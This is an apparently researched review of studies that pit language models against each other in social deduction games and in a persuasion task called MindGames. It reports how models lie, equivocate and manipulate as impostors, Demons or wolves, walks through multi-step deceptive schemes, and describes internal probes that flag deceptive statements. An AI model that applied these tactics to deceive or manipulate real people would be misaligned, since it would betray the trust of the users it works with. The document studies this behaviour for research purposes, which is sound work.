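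In half of the games, the Jester learned by writing notes after each game and reading them before the next. With the notes, the Jester's win rate rose from 30 to 70 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 40 to 60 for Llama, but fell from 70 to 60 for GPT-4.1. Each figure comes from ten games in which the same named player was always the Jester. When Mittal reran GPT-4.1 with about 30 games per condition and shuffled the roles, the notes raised its win rate from 63 to 93 per cent. The abstract's claim that learning hurts GPT-4.1 is therefore probably wrong, and the results for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama need the same check.

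Mittal also sorted the notes by depth. About 15 per cent of DeepSeek's 52 notes distinguished looking like a wolf from looking like a villager, for example by advising the Jester when a vote against the crowd would seem wolf-like. Only 5 per cent of GPT-4.1's notes and none of Llama's did this. DeepSeek also gained most from its notes in the main experiment, but three models are too few to establish a link between depth and gain, and GPT-4.1's gain in the rerun was almost as large. No people played the game, so the models' play as wolves cannot be compared with human play.

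### League tables

Two organisations have ranked general-purpose models by having them play Werewolf against each other. The French start-up Foaster.ai ran 210 games among seven models in 2025, ten for each pair. In each game, one model played the two wolves and another played the four villagers. The villagers included a seer and a witch, who had one potion to save a player and one to kill a player. The players elected a mayor to break ties.

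GPT-5 won 96.7 per cent of its games and had an Elo rating of 1,492 among these seven models, according to The Decoder, a news site. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 63.3 per cent and 1,261, and OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B came last with 15 per cent and 980.

Foaster also measured what it calls manipulation, the share of days on which the village votes out one of its own while the model plays the wolves. GPT-5's rate was 93 per cent on both the first and second days. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 60 per cent on the first day to 44 on the second, and Kimi-K2 fell from 53 to 30. Most of these results are weak evidence of manipulation. After one death in the night, two wolves and three villagers remain, so a random vote would remove a villager 60 per cent of the time. On the first day, only GPT-5 did clearly better than that, and Kimi-K2 did slightly worse.

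In some games, Foaster measured vote swings by asking players after each message how willing they were to vote out a particular suspect. In one game, after a villager named Bob said he would vote for Nina, a wolf, two other villagers' willingness to do the same rose from 73 to 85 per cent and from 70 to 80 per cent. Unlike win rates and eliminations, this measure ties a change of mind to one message. It is weaker than the test by Zhang and colleagues, in which players vote on a team with and without a message. Suspicion of Nina had been growing for most of the day, so the two villagers might have become more willing to vote for her anyway. A player's reported willingness may also differ from how it would have voted.

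In February 2026, Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle added Werewolf to their Game Arena, a platform that already ranked models at chess. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led at the launch, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. Google presents the game partly as a safe way to test whether models notice manipulation. Neither league table includes games against people.

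## Among Us and Blood on the Clocktower: how models lie when their role requires it

A wolf can win at Werewolf without lying convincingly if the villagers vote badly, so ranking models by wins gives little information about how they deceive. Researchers have studied deception more closely in two other games. Impostors in Among Us have to explain where they were when a player died. Evil players in Blood on the Clocktower have to keep up false identities against opponents whose special powers may expose them.

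Among Us is a video game set on a spaceship. Most players are crewmates, who go from room to room completing small tasks. One or more are impostors, who pretend to do the same and kill crewmates when nobody is looking. When a player finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors talk and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they finish all their tasks or eject every impostor, and the impostors win once there are as many of them as crewmates. A crewmate can have better evidence than most Werewolf villagers, because she may have seen somebody walk away from the body.

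Blood on the Clocktower is a party game in which a Good team faces a smaller Evil team whose members know each other. One Evil player is the Demon, who kills someone each night, and the others are Minions, who help the Demon. Each day the players vote on whom to execute, and Good wins by executing the Demon. Dead players can keep talking. Every player has a role with its own power, which often reveals something about the other players. That information can be wrong, because a player may be drunk or poisoned without knowing it. Good players therefore have to judge both whether a speaker is lying and whether an honest speaker has bad information.

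### Denials and counter-accusations in 2023

*Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) was among the first papers to measure how well language models lie in such a game. Players start locked in a house with four rooms and search for the key, while one of them, the killer, tries to murder the rest. Anyone in the room during a murder learns who the killer is. After each murder, every survivor makes one statement, and the group votes on whom to banish.

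The killers mostly denied everything and blamed somebody else. In one game, Sally said she had seen Lena kill Bryce in the hallway. Lena replied that she had been in the bathroom the whole time and that Sally was trying to frame her. Tim, who had seen nothing, found Sally more convincing.

Discussion helped the innocent players overall. When GPT-3 Curie played every seat, they banished the killer in 33 per cent of games without discussion and 55 per cent with it. Most of that gain came from players who had not seen the murder. Eyewitnesses' share of correct votes fell from 82 to 70 per cent after discussion, even though their prompts had told them who the killer was. Eyewitnesses played by GPT-3.5 always voted correctly, with or without discussion.

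O'Gara also compared killers of different ability by having each of four models play the killer against innocents run by each of the four, with 50 or 100 games per pairing. The table gives the share of games in which the innocents banished the killer.

| Innocents | GPT-3 Ada as killer | GPT-3 Curie as killer | GPT-3.5 as killer | GPT-4 as killer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 32% | 48% | 14% | 25% |
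| GPT-3 Curie | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 68% | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 72% | 46% | 26% |

The more advanced killer escaped banishment more often in 18 of the 24 comparisons between two killers that faced the same innocents. The only clear improvement in the table is from the GPT-3 models, Ada and Curie, to the later models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The later model did better in all 16 comparisons between these two groups. In the other eight, which compare Ada with Curie or GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, the more advanced killer did better only twice. O'Gara notes that GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on most measures.

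He attributes the advantage to better lying. The more advanced killers murdered in front of a witness about as often as the others (20 per cent of murders, compared with 21), so they weren't much more careful. But players who had seen nothing and had to rely on the discussion were less likely to vote against the more advanced killer in 19 of the 24 comparisons. This is reasonable but indirect evidence. More advanced killers also tended to wait longer before their first murder, and more innocents escaped the house in their games, so the groups that voted were not the same. Nobody swapped one killer's statements for another's while keeping the rest of the game fixed.

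### Producing lies and detecting them

Chi, Mao and Tang (2024), in *AMONGAGENTS*, turned Among Us into a text game and concluded that the best models of the time understood the rules and made sensible decisions. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, used a text version to compare 18 proprietary and open-weight models. They rated the models' success as impostors with a score called Deception Elo and separately assessed how well they detected impostors.

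Models trained with reinforcement learning, including the reasoning models of that period, were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. One possible reason is that impostors have a simpler task. They know everyone's side and have one goal to pursue, while crewmates have to draw conclusions from limited evidence. Results from AvalonBench in 2023 suggested the same asymmetry, with ChatGPT doing slightly better than a scripted player as Evil and much worse as Good.

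However, a rating based on wins measures more than the ability to lie. An impostor who picks the right moment to kill may never have to answer an accusation, and a model that plans its movements well will raise its rating without becoming more persuasive.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also looked for deception inside the models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activations while it followed instructions to pretend to be honest or dishonest. When applied to the game, the probes reached an AUROC above 95 per cent, which means that a probe scores a deceptive statement higher than an honest one more than 95 times in 100. The probes worked even when given only the statement, without the reasoning that led to it.

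This is much better than human players did at flagging lies in Wongkamjan and colleagues' Diplomacy games. But a probe needs access to the speaker's internal states, which no player has. The probe may also be detecting that the model is playing a dishonest character, which would be easier than telling whether a particular sentence is false. The team also found two internal features that signalled deception well, but changing them did not make the model lie less.

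### Vague answers from a weak model

Most of this work measures whether deception succeeded, but *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) examined what the impostors said. Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crewmates and impostors, with four to eight players. Llama 3.2, an open model Meta released in 2024, controlled every player. At each meeting, the surviving players talked for three rounds and voted privately, and the game then revealed whether the ejected player had been an impostor.

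They sorted the impostors' deceptive statements using interpersonal deception theory, an account of how people mislead each other in conversation. It distinguishes these strategies:

- *falsification*: stating something false, such as an invented alibi
- *concealment*: leaving out something the listener would want to know
- *equivocation*: being vague or hedging, so that the speaker can later deny having meant anything in particular

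The models deceived mostly by equivocating and rarely by stating outright falsehoods. Deceptive language became more common when the impostor was under social pressure, but it was not reliably linked to winning. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that vagueness is the low-risk compromise between training that rewards factual accuracy and a role that rewards misleading people.

Their other analysis suggests a simpler factor that contributes to the same result. They labelled every utterance by its function and found that nearly all utterances by both crewmates and impostors were directives, which try to get the listener to do something. Their example is "Let's all check Electrical next." A proposal like that is neither true nor false, so a player who mostly makes proposals will rarely be caught in a lie. Impostors made slightly more statements of fact than crewmates did, mainly denials and explanations.

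The study covers many games but only one model, Llama 3.2, so it supports conclusions about that model more than about language models in general. By 2026, Llama 3.2 was far behind the best models. Because it also played the crewmates, there is more than one possible explanation for why equivocation wasn't linked to winning. Equivocation may be a poor way to deceive other players, or these crewmates may have voted without paying much attention to what the impostors said.

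Milkowski and Weninger's regression on game outcomes somewhat supports the explanation that listeners were inattentive, because the number of discussions and the length of speeches had almost no effect on whether the crew won. More impostors made a crew win much less likely, and more ejections made it more likely. The effect of ejections partly follows from the rules, because ejecting every impostor is one of the two ways a crew can win.

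Whether talk helps the majority seems to depend on how the game organises it. *Hoodwinked* found a clear benefit. According to a survey, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Huang and Xiao tested this in Mafia with groups of language-model agents. When all the agents spoke at once, they identified the hidden enemies better than silent groups did, in all nine group compositions with 8 to 46 players. When they took turns, most of that advantage disappeared. In groups of 70, agents that read eight statements a day did worse than agents that read none. A likely reason is that speaking in turn lets an early accusation, true or false, influence everything said after it. It is therefore unsafe to compare win rates between games with different speaking rules.

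### Deceiving by movement

Human players of Among Us spend much of their effort on looking innocent, but in a text game an impostor fakes a task by picking an item from a menu. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) recreates the game in Minecraft to capture that effort. Eight players, two of them impostors, move through a three-dimensional map. The models see images of what is in front of them and write short programs that make their characters walk, do tasks or attack. They can talk only during meetings.

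Two of the researchers read the logs of 48 games and found 23 kinds of deception, 11 of them nonverbal. Impostors stood at a task station and pretended to work, followed a victim before striking, waited until no witness was near, or fled after a kill. Some reported the body themselves. More rarely, an impostor sacrificed the other impostor to look trustworthy. The 12 verbal kinds included invented alibis, false eyewitness reports and accusations against the accuser. A language model then labelled the remaining games, agreeing with the researchers nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

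In a first comparison, impostors that could use only their own field of view killed nobody in ten games. The team then gave every agent a map of each player's last known position and kept it for the remaining experiments. The reported deception by movement therefore comes from agents with information that a human player would have to remember or guess.

The team next varied how the impostors worked, for example whether an agent kept a running record of its beliefs about each player, planned ahead or received written advice on deception. They played 192 matches using GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B. The impostors' win rate changed with these settings even with the same underlying model. Each setting had only two versions, so one was bound to win more often, and the size of the difference matters more than its existence.

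Ahn and colleagues conclude that non-verbal deception contributes more to winning than talk does. Among the models they compared, imitating a crewmate's ordinary behaviour most clearly distinguished winners from losers. The causation may run partly the other way, because an impostor who survives longer has more time to pretend to do tasks. Some of the best models won mainly through convincing movement and others through confident lies at meetings.

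They also found that models that played well as impostors tended to play well as crewmates, which seems to contradict Golechha and Garriga-Alonso. The two results are compatible, because a strong model may be better than a weak one at both deceiving and detecting lies, with a larger lead in deceiving. Still, the Minecraft result makes it less plausible that deception is a separate talent that some models have and others lack.

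### Model liars and human liars in Mafia

Unlike these studies, *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compares models' lies with people's, using the game Mafia. Kao and colleagues ran 35 games between GPT-4o agents and gave the transcripts, without the roles, to a detector built on GPT-4-Turbo, which had to name the mafia. They also gave it transcripts of games between people. The detector was less accurate on the games between models, which they take as a sign that the models deceived better than people did.

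This result could come from better lies or from weaker play by the villagers. A reader of the transcript depends on what the honest players notice and say, and polite general remarks provide little evidence. Weaker play would also fit the results for GRAIL, the Avalon agent, which got more out of what people said than out of what other agents said. The detector is also a 2023 model, and it may recognize the nervousness and slips of human liars but miss the signs that a language model is lying. Testing people as detectors on the same transcripts would show more directly whether models can fool them.

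*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) separates the liar's contribution from the listeners'. It reduces Mafia to three speakers: a mafioso, a detective and a villager. Overnight, the mafioso has killed another villager and the detective has learned who the mafioso is. The three then talk and vote, so the villager decides the game. The paper changes the model in one role while keeping the others the same, which gives separate scores for deceiving, detecting and disclosing what one knows. Each combination is played 100 times.

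In one of these games, Claude Sonnet 4 played the mafioso, Alice, and DeepSeek V3.1 played both Bob, the detective, and Diana, the villager. Bob knew that Alice was guilty, but at first he only urged caution and hinted that he was the detective. Later he accused Alice and said Diana was her accomplice. Diana knew this was false, so she had good reason to doubt the rest of what Bob said, and the players arrested him. Alice had said little except that she was asking questions because she wanted to solve the murder. Counting her win as a successful deception would overstate her role, since the result was largely due to Bob's mistakes.

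### Astra and Opus at the Clocktower

*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) has the strongest recent models play a harder game, Blood on the Clocktower. Dwarkesh Patel, an interview podcast host, spent about $20,000 to have the models play each other and published the results on 5 November 2026. His ranking uses 386 games. In each, copies of one model made up the Good team and copies of another made up the Evil team.

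GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, came first. It rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. By the Elo formula, Astra should win about 92 per cent of their games. Ariel Blanco, writing for the web-hosting company Donweb, summarises more of Patel's figures in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, rated below Opus 4.6 and 580 points below Astra. Astra should therefore win about 97 per cent of its games against GPT-5.4.

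Patel credits the improvement to long-term coherence, coordination between agents and strategic reasoning. Those are plausible causes, but a better grasp of the complicated rulebook could also explain the higher ratings. He also writes that the games expose the limits of current models' reasoning and long-term strategy, so he doesn't take the gains to mean that the models play well.

### The Demon that exposed its own ally

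In one game that Patel describes, Astra played the Evil team and Claude Opus 5.5 played the Good team. Harper was the Demon. Alex, one of the Minions, was the Baron, whose power doesn't require him to stay alive.

Two Good roles matter here. The Investigator receives information about who the Evil players might be, and the Undertaker learns the true role of a player whom the others have executed. Alex whispered to Harper that he was "expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper." The plan then went as follows:

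| Event | What the Evil team knows | What the Good players believe |
|---|---|---|
| Alex privately suggests that Harper accuse him | Harper is the Demon and Alex is a Minion | Each knows only their own role and information |
| Harper claims to be the Investigator and points to Alex | The claim is false and the accusation is true | Harper may be honest, and Alex is a serious suspect |
| The players execute Alex | Evil has lost a Minion it could spare | They hope to have killed an Evil player |
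| The Undertaker learns that Alex was the Baron | The evidence that Alex planned for has arrived | The Undertaker knows that Alex was Evil and concludes that Harper told the truth |
| The Undertaker tells everyone | The most trusted player at the table is the Demon | They believe the Undertaker, and therefore Harper |

Harper came under little suspicion after that and went on killing Good players at night until Evil won.

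The only lie in the scheme was Harper's claim to be the Investigator. The evidence that made it convincing was all true and came from an honest opponent, the Undertaker. He was right about Alex and right that Harper had pointed to an Evil player, but he wrongly concluded that Harper must be Good. An Evil player can know who is Evil without the Investigator's power.

The earlier calculation about Alice's accusation shows where the error lies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Good players think Harper's claim is genuine with probability 0.6, and that a real Investigator would point to a player who turns out to be Evil 80 per cent of the time. If they assume that a lying Demon would expose an ally only 5 per cent of the time, then after the Undertaker's report their probability that Harper is genuine is

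(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96

The ploy works on opponents who believe nobody would try it. If they think a Demon would do it half the time, the same report raises the probability only to 0.71. If a Demon would do it as often as a real Investigator would be right, the report gives no information about Harper, and the probability stays at 0.6.

Alex's whisper also shows deeper reasoning than most of what earlier agents displayed. He expects the other players to believe that the Undertaker knows what Alex was, a chain of beliefs with three minds in it. He also wrote down the whisper's effect before it happened, whereas no part of CICERO had planned the effect on England when it promised to defend England in the North Sea.

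It is less clear whether the model worked this out on the spot. Giving up a teammate to gain trust is an old tactic in Mafia. The trained wolves in Xu and colleagues' Werewolf study voted against a partner whom the seer had exposed, and Ahn and colleagues' impostors sometimes sacrificed each other. Astra has probably read many human accounts of the tactic, but it still had to recognise that a Baron was the right ally to lose and that the Undertaker would supply the proof.

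### Preparing an explanation before the event

In Patel's other example, Opus 5.5 played Evil and Opus 4.6 played Good. Harper was now on the Good side as the Saint, and Good loses immediately if the players execute the Saint. The players correctly suspected that Jules was the Demon, and Harper was urging them on. One Minion had a power that would make her the Demon if Jules died.

She joined the calls for Jules's execution and proposed a test. If Jules died and the game went on, that would suggest he hadn't been the Demon, so Harper must have been lying about being the Saint and the players should execute Harper the next day. Harper agreed, sure that Jules's death would end the game. Jules, who knew about his successor, used his last words to remind everyone to hold Harper to the bargain.

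The Minion noted in her private reasoning that if she inherited the Demon's role, the others would have no way to know. She knew why the game would continue, and she gave the others a false explanation in advance. They could have seen through it, because the list of possible roles is public in Clocktower and everyone could know that some Minion might be able to take over from a dead Demon. To do so, the copies of Opus 4.6 at the table needed to keep that possibility in mind despite having a simpler explanation.

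Patel chose these two games because the play struck him, so they indicate what the models can do when they play well. Finding out how often models try such schemes, and how often the schemes fail, would require a count across all the games. That count is possible because, according to Blanco, a public website holds 538 of the games with every player's reasoning.

### How far to trust the Clocktower ratings

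The ranking comes from a journalist's own project and has not been peer reviewed, but its main result is probably right. Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* describes an independent test of models in the same game. Each match has eight players and consists of two games, in which the models swap sides while the roles stay the same. In Clocktower Radio's May 2026 table, the two leaders, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, had ratings of 1747 and 1743, with margins of error of about 100 points after 34 and 26 matches. A four-point lead is meaningless with margins that large, but if Patel's ratings have roughly similar margins, a 430-point gap would be hard to produce by luck.

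The 92 per cent figure is less reliable than the models' ranking. It comes from a formula fitted to games among all the models, and any two of them can have met only a few times. If ten models had taken part, 386 games would average between eight and nine per pair.

A single rating also combines skill at playing Good with skill at playing Evil. Clocktower Radio reports the two separately. MiMo-V2.5-Pro won 88 per cent of its games as Good and 58 per cent as Evil, while Kimi K2.6 won 76 and 74 per cent. Blanco reports a similar split in Patel's results. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were almost equal as Evil, and OpenAI's lead came from the Good side, where its models were more sceptical of a single piece of evidence. Blanco's article is a second-hand summary and doesn't give the separate ratings, but if it is right, the leading companies' models differ mostly in how well they resist lies,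 a skill in which Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found models lagging in 2025.

Results also depend on how a test presents the game to the models. Clocktower Radio makes each model compress its memory of the game, as human players have to, and consider several possible versions of events before it acts. The developers say that play improved significantly for all models after they added the second requirement, even for reasoning models that might have been expected to do this unprompted. DeepRole and GRAIL got much of their strength in Avalon from the same idea, since both score whole assignments of roles rather than single suspects. A model's rating therefore depends partly on the software around it, so Patel's figures can't be compared with Clocktower Radio's.

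Nobody has reported games with people in either test. Every lie in Patel's games had to fool a language model, so the games don't show whether people would have been fooled. A player from a regular Clocktower group might have asked at once why the Investigator was so conveniently right, or might have believed the lie.

Human teammates often misunderstand each other's hints. When Alex proposed his own execution, he could expect Harper to understand the plan and carry it out, because Harper was the same model with a different prompt. Using copies could also hurt a team, since an inference that persuades one copy is likely to persuade the rest. The whole Good team accepted the Undertaker's conclusion about Harper, and a mixed team might have included a player who doubted it.

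### Agent Island

*Agent Island*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, has models compete as individuals rather than in teams of copies. They cooperate, fight and persuade each other in a game with a single winner, and in the last round they vote between the finalists. Across 999 games with 49 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with a skill score of 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex with 2.86.

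The scores come from a Plackett–Luce model, which extends Elo from pairs to groups. Each player's chance of finishing first is its strength divided by the sum of all players' strengths. If the published scores are natural logarithms of strength, as is usual, GPT-5.5's lead of 2.54 over GPT-5.2 makes it e^2.54, or about 12.7, times as strong. It would then finish ahead of GPT-5.2 about 93 per cent of the time, nearly the same margin as Astra's over Opus 4.6 in Clocktower. The Agent Island model also estimates the uncertainty of each score, which a plain Elo table leaves out.

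In the final votes, voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own provider than one from another company. The preference was strongest among OpenAI's models and weakest among Anthropic's. Voters might prefer a familiar style of argument, since models from one company share much of their training. Whatever the cause, some of a model's success at persuasion can come from having voters from its own provider. Every teammate in Patel's ranking games was a copy of the same model, so those games didn't test how well Astra would coordinate a lie with a partner from another company.

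## MindGames: inferring a hidden mind compared with persuading a person

When a model wins at Clocktower, it is hard to tell how much of its success comes from reading the other players, persuading them, or knowing the rules. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, and his colleagues designed a short persuasion task called MindGames that makes it easier to separate these skills. Language models did badly when they had to find out a scripted opponent's preferences, but well when they had to persuade a person.

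### Predicting a player and acting on the prediction

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish *literal theory of mind*, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional theory of mind*, the ability to adapt to a particular partner by responding rationally to its behavior. A child who says where Sally will look for her marble shows the literal ability. People who can predict someone usually use the prediction when they act, so psychologists can test the literal ability and assume the functional one. Riemer and colleagues argue that nobody can assume this about language models.

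The simplest evidence comes from rock-paper-scissors. Each model played 100 rounds against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player who noticed the pattern could earn almost 1 point per round. The researchers also asked each model to predict the opponent's next move, and calculated what it would have scored if it had acted on those predictions.

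| Player | Correct predictions | Points missed per round | Points missed if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting program | 97% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1, smaller 32B version | 64% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Random play misses 1 point per round. Llama 2 did little better, although it nearly always predicted the opponent's next move correctly. Llama 3, a later model, still missed 0.24 points per round when it was told the opponent's actual next move.

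The DeepSeek model shows the opposite pattern. It exploited the opponent almost perfectly but often predicted it wrongly when asked. It did much worse against a tit-for-tat opponent, which reacts to the other player's last move, and missed 0.91 points per round. For these models, then, the ability to predict an opponent is a poor guide to the ability to exploit it, and vice versa. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the same problem a "knowing-doing gap".

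### How MindGames works

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* introduced MindGames in July 2025. In this game, a persuader exchanges messages with a target, who must choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader may have to ask for the information they need, whereas rock-paper-scissors players can learn everything they need from their opponent's moves. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of three attributes, which in the AI policy scenario are safety and control, development speed, and public trust.

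The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose a particular proposal. The target knows only five of the effects and has its own preferences. The persuader can send eight messages of up to 300 characters each, and succeeds by disclosing some of the missing facts and withholding others.

The researchers generated the games so that the target always chooses the persuader's proposal only if it learns two particular facts without learning too much else. The target starts out preferring a proposal that the persuader doesn't want, and if it learned all the facts, it would choose another proposal that the persuader doesn't want.

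In the original study, the target is a program. It always picks the proposal that best fits its preferences and what it knows, and if two proposals tie, it keeps the one it preferred earlier. It answers questions truthfully but never offers information unprompted. It accepts every fact the persuader discloses, makes no inferences about what the persuader has left out, and is unaffected by flattery or rhetoric. GPT-4o sorts the persuader's messages into disclosures and questions, and the program sends scripted replies.

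In the *revealed* condition, the persuader can see the target's preferences and which facts the target knows, but in the *hidden* condition it has to find these out through conversation. Moore and colleagues use the term *planning theory of mind* for the ability to learn these things about someone and use them to change that person's choice.

(A different work with the same name, *MINDGAMES* (2026), describes an arena from a 2025 competition in which 944 submitted agents played Colonel Blotto, the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Codenames and Secret Mafia. It does not include the persuasion task.)

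### One target in both conditions

Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the proposals have the following effects. An asterisk marks a fact the target doesn't know.

| Proposal | Safety and control | Development speed | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no effect | raises* | no effect |
| B | no effect | raises* | raises* |
| C | lowers* | no effect | raises |

The target likes all three attributes. It counts each known rise as 1 and each known fall as −1, and ignores changes it doesn't know about.

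| What the persuader has disclosed | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A raises speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, which it preferred first |
| A raises speed, and C lowers safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

In the revealed condition, the persuader can work this out before saying anything and win with one message containing the two facts in the third row.

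In the hidden condition, revealing the same two facts still wins, but the persuader can't know that without asking. A target that disliked fast development would think less of A after hearing that A speeds it up. The persuader should ask "What do you know about the proposals?" and "How do you feel about safety, speed and trust?" before disclosing anything. A persuader who skips the questions and explains all three proposals in full makes B the target's favourite and has no facts left to change its mind.

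Guessing rarely works. Of the nine facts, the persuader needs to disclose two and avoid two, and the other five make no difference. If a persuader discloses n facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of success is

P = (7/9)^n × (1 − 2 × (6/7)^n + (5/7)^n)

The first factor is the chance of never disclosing a harmful fact, and the bracket is the chance of having disclosed both needed facts. The result peaks at 7.5 per cent when n = 6. The original study rounded this up to 10 per cent as its baseline for chance.

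### People against o1-preview

Moore and colleagues had 124 people play about 200 games in each condition and gave the same games to several language models. They mainly compared people with OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024.

In the revealed condition, o1-preview persuaded the target in 78 per cent of games, compared with 22 per cent for people. In the hidden condition, people succeeded in 29 per cent of games and o1-preview did worse. The paper calls the human score "11% higher" (p = 0.006), which must mean 11 percentage points and puts o1-preview at about 18 per cent. The paper also reports that o1-preview "gained 68%" in the revealed condition, which would put its hidden-condition score at 10 per cent. The 18 per cent figure is more likely to be right, because a 19-point gap over this many games would have given a far smaller p-value.

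The models lost mainly because they asked too little about the target. People asked about everything they needed to know about the target in around 40 per cent of games, and no model did so in more than 23 per cent. In its first message, o1-preview disclosed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. People's success rate rose from zero after one message to 29 per cent after eight, whereas the models did no better with eight messages than with one.

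Human scores were also low and varied widely, with some participants winning all their games and others winning none. A persuader must track up to 17 pieces of information, and the researchers suspect that many participants never fully understood the instructions.

Further tests, with 20 games each, gave o1-preview different kinds of help. A hint that it might want to ask about the target's preferences did not improve its results. Its success rate rose to 60 per cent when the prompt included an example of a perfectly played game, and to 80 per cent when the model had to choose from a list of possible actions that included asking about the target's knowledge and preferences. So o1-preview could use the answers to such questions well, but it rarely asked them on its own.

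### Three experiments with o3

The sequel, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, appeared in February 2026. It tests o3, a stronger OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, and replaces the program with people in two of its three experiments.

Experiment 1 repeated the original study, with o3 playing about 200 games per condition. The scores for people come from the original 124 participants.

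Experiment 2 had 152 human participants, some playing targets and some playing persuaders. The researchers assigned the targets' preferences. Targets earned a dollar whenever they chose the best proposal for those preferences, and persuaders earned a dollar whenever they succeeded.

In Experiment 3, some of the 79 participants were targets who acted on their own preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey. A persuader could now also win by changing what the target cared about.

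The table gives the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | People, hidden | o3, hidden | People, revealed | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| 2. Person with assigned preferences | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| 3. Person with their own preferences | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 did much worse than people in the hidden condition, and its 6 per cent was no better than chance. Against human targets, it did at least as well as the human persuaders in both conditions. Its leads were probably not due to chance in the revealed condition, but they could have been in the hidden condition (p = 0.10 and 0.58).

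The scores with human targets rest on few games. The researchers dropped every game in which the target's first choice didn't match the stated preferences, because the target might not have been following them. They also dropped unfinished games, removing 229 of 413 games in total in Experiment 2 and 276 of 422 in Experiment 3. The 94 per cent for o3 comes from only 18 games. With the mismatched games included, o3's lead in the hidden condition of Experiment 3 became statistically significant, so the exclusions didn't create its advantage.

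Persuaders also behaved differently with human targets. The table shows how many questions they asked about the target's knowledge or preferences, and how many facts they disclosed, on average per hidden game.

| Experiment | Questions by people | Questions by o3 | Disclosures by people | Disclosures by o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |

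In every experiment, o3 asked less than people did and disclosed about twice as much. In one hidden game against the program, it opened by praising proposal A for speeding up development and raising public trust, both of which the target disliked. o3 didn't ask about the target's preferences until its fourth message, and it lost. In Experiment 2, it asked almost nothing and still won half of its hidden games.

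CICERO was much less persuasive than people, but the players it faced were watching for computer programs. Participants in MindGames did not know whether the persuader was a person or o3.

### Does persuading people require a model of their minds?

Moore and colleagues conclude that it is possible to persuade people without planning theory of mind. To succeed reliably against the program in the hidden condition, a player must find out what the target knows and wants, and o3 failed at this. Yet o3 persuaded people at least as often as human persuaders did.

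The MindGames paper proposes that people and o3 have different styles of theory of mind. People can use a *causal* model, in which beliefs and desires produce behaviour, so changing a belief changes what someone does. On this account, o3 relies on *associations*, such as a learned link between certain kinds of argument and agreement. Associations are enough when the prompt lists the target's preferences, because o3 can match those preferences to the proposals.

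The human persuaders seem to have relied on associations too when their targets were people. The researchers calculated what the program would have chosen after hearing the facts disclosed in each conversation. In the hidden games of Experiment 2, disclosures by people and by o3 would each have persuaded the program only 2 per cent of the time, but the human persuaders won 34 per cent of those games. Moore and colleagues suggest that planning around another person's mind takes effort, and that people do it mainly when nothing easier works.

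This is good evidence that success at persuading people doesn't show that a model understands them. The claim that o3 has no causal model of other minds is harder to establish, because there are other explanations for both its failure with the program and its success with people.

### What human targets added

One possibility is that human targets made persuasion easier by volunteering what they wanted, whereas the program speaks only when asked. A target might write "Which option should I pick to maximize environmental benefits?", which reveals a preference before the persuader asks. Human targets supplied about as much information as the program did, even though persuaders asked them far fewer questions. For o3, this would make the hidden condition much more like the revealed one, where it was already strong.

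Moore and colleagues accept this but argue that it can't be the full explanation. If persuaders had simply learned more from talkative targets and then chosen the right facts, those facts would have convinced the program as well, but the facts they chose rarely would have.

The other difference is how the targets chose. In Experiment 2, people made the same choice as the program would have in 61 per cent of games. In another 20 per cent, they made a different choice that was just as good for them, given what they knew. When proposals tie, the program keeps its earlier favourite, so a persuader gains nothing by making another proposal equally good, whereas a person may go along with someone who cares more about the outcome. In the remaining 19 per cent, people chose a proposal that was better for them than the program's choice, once all the facts were counted, and the program never did better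 than the people.

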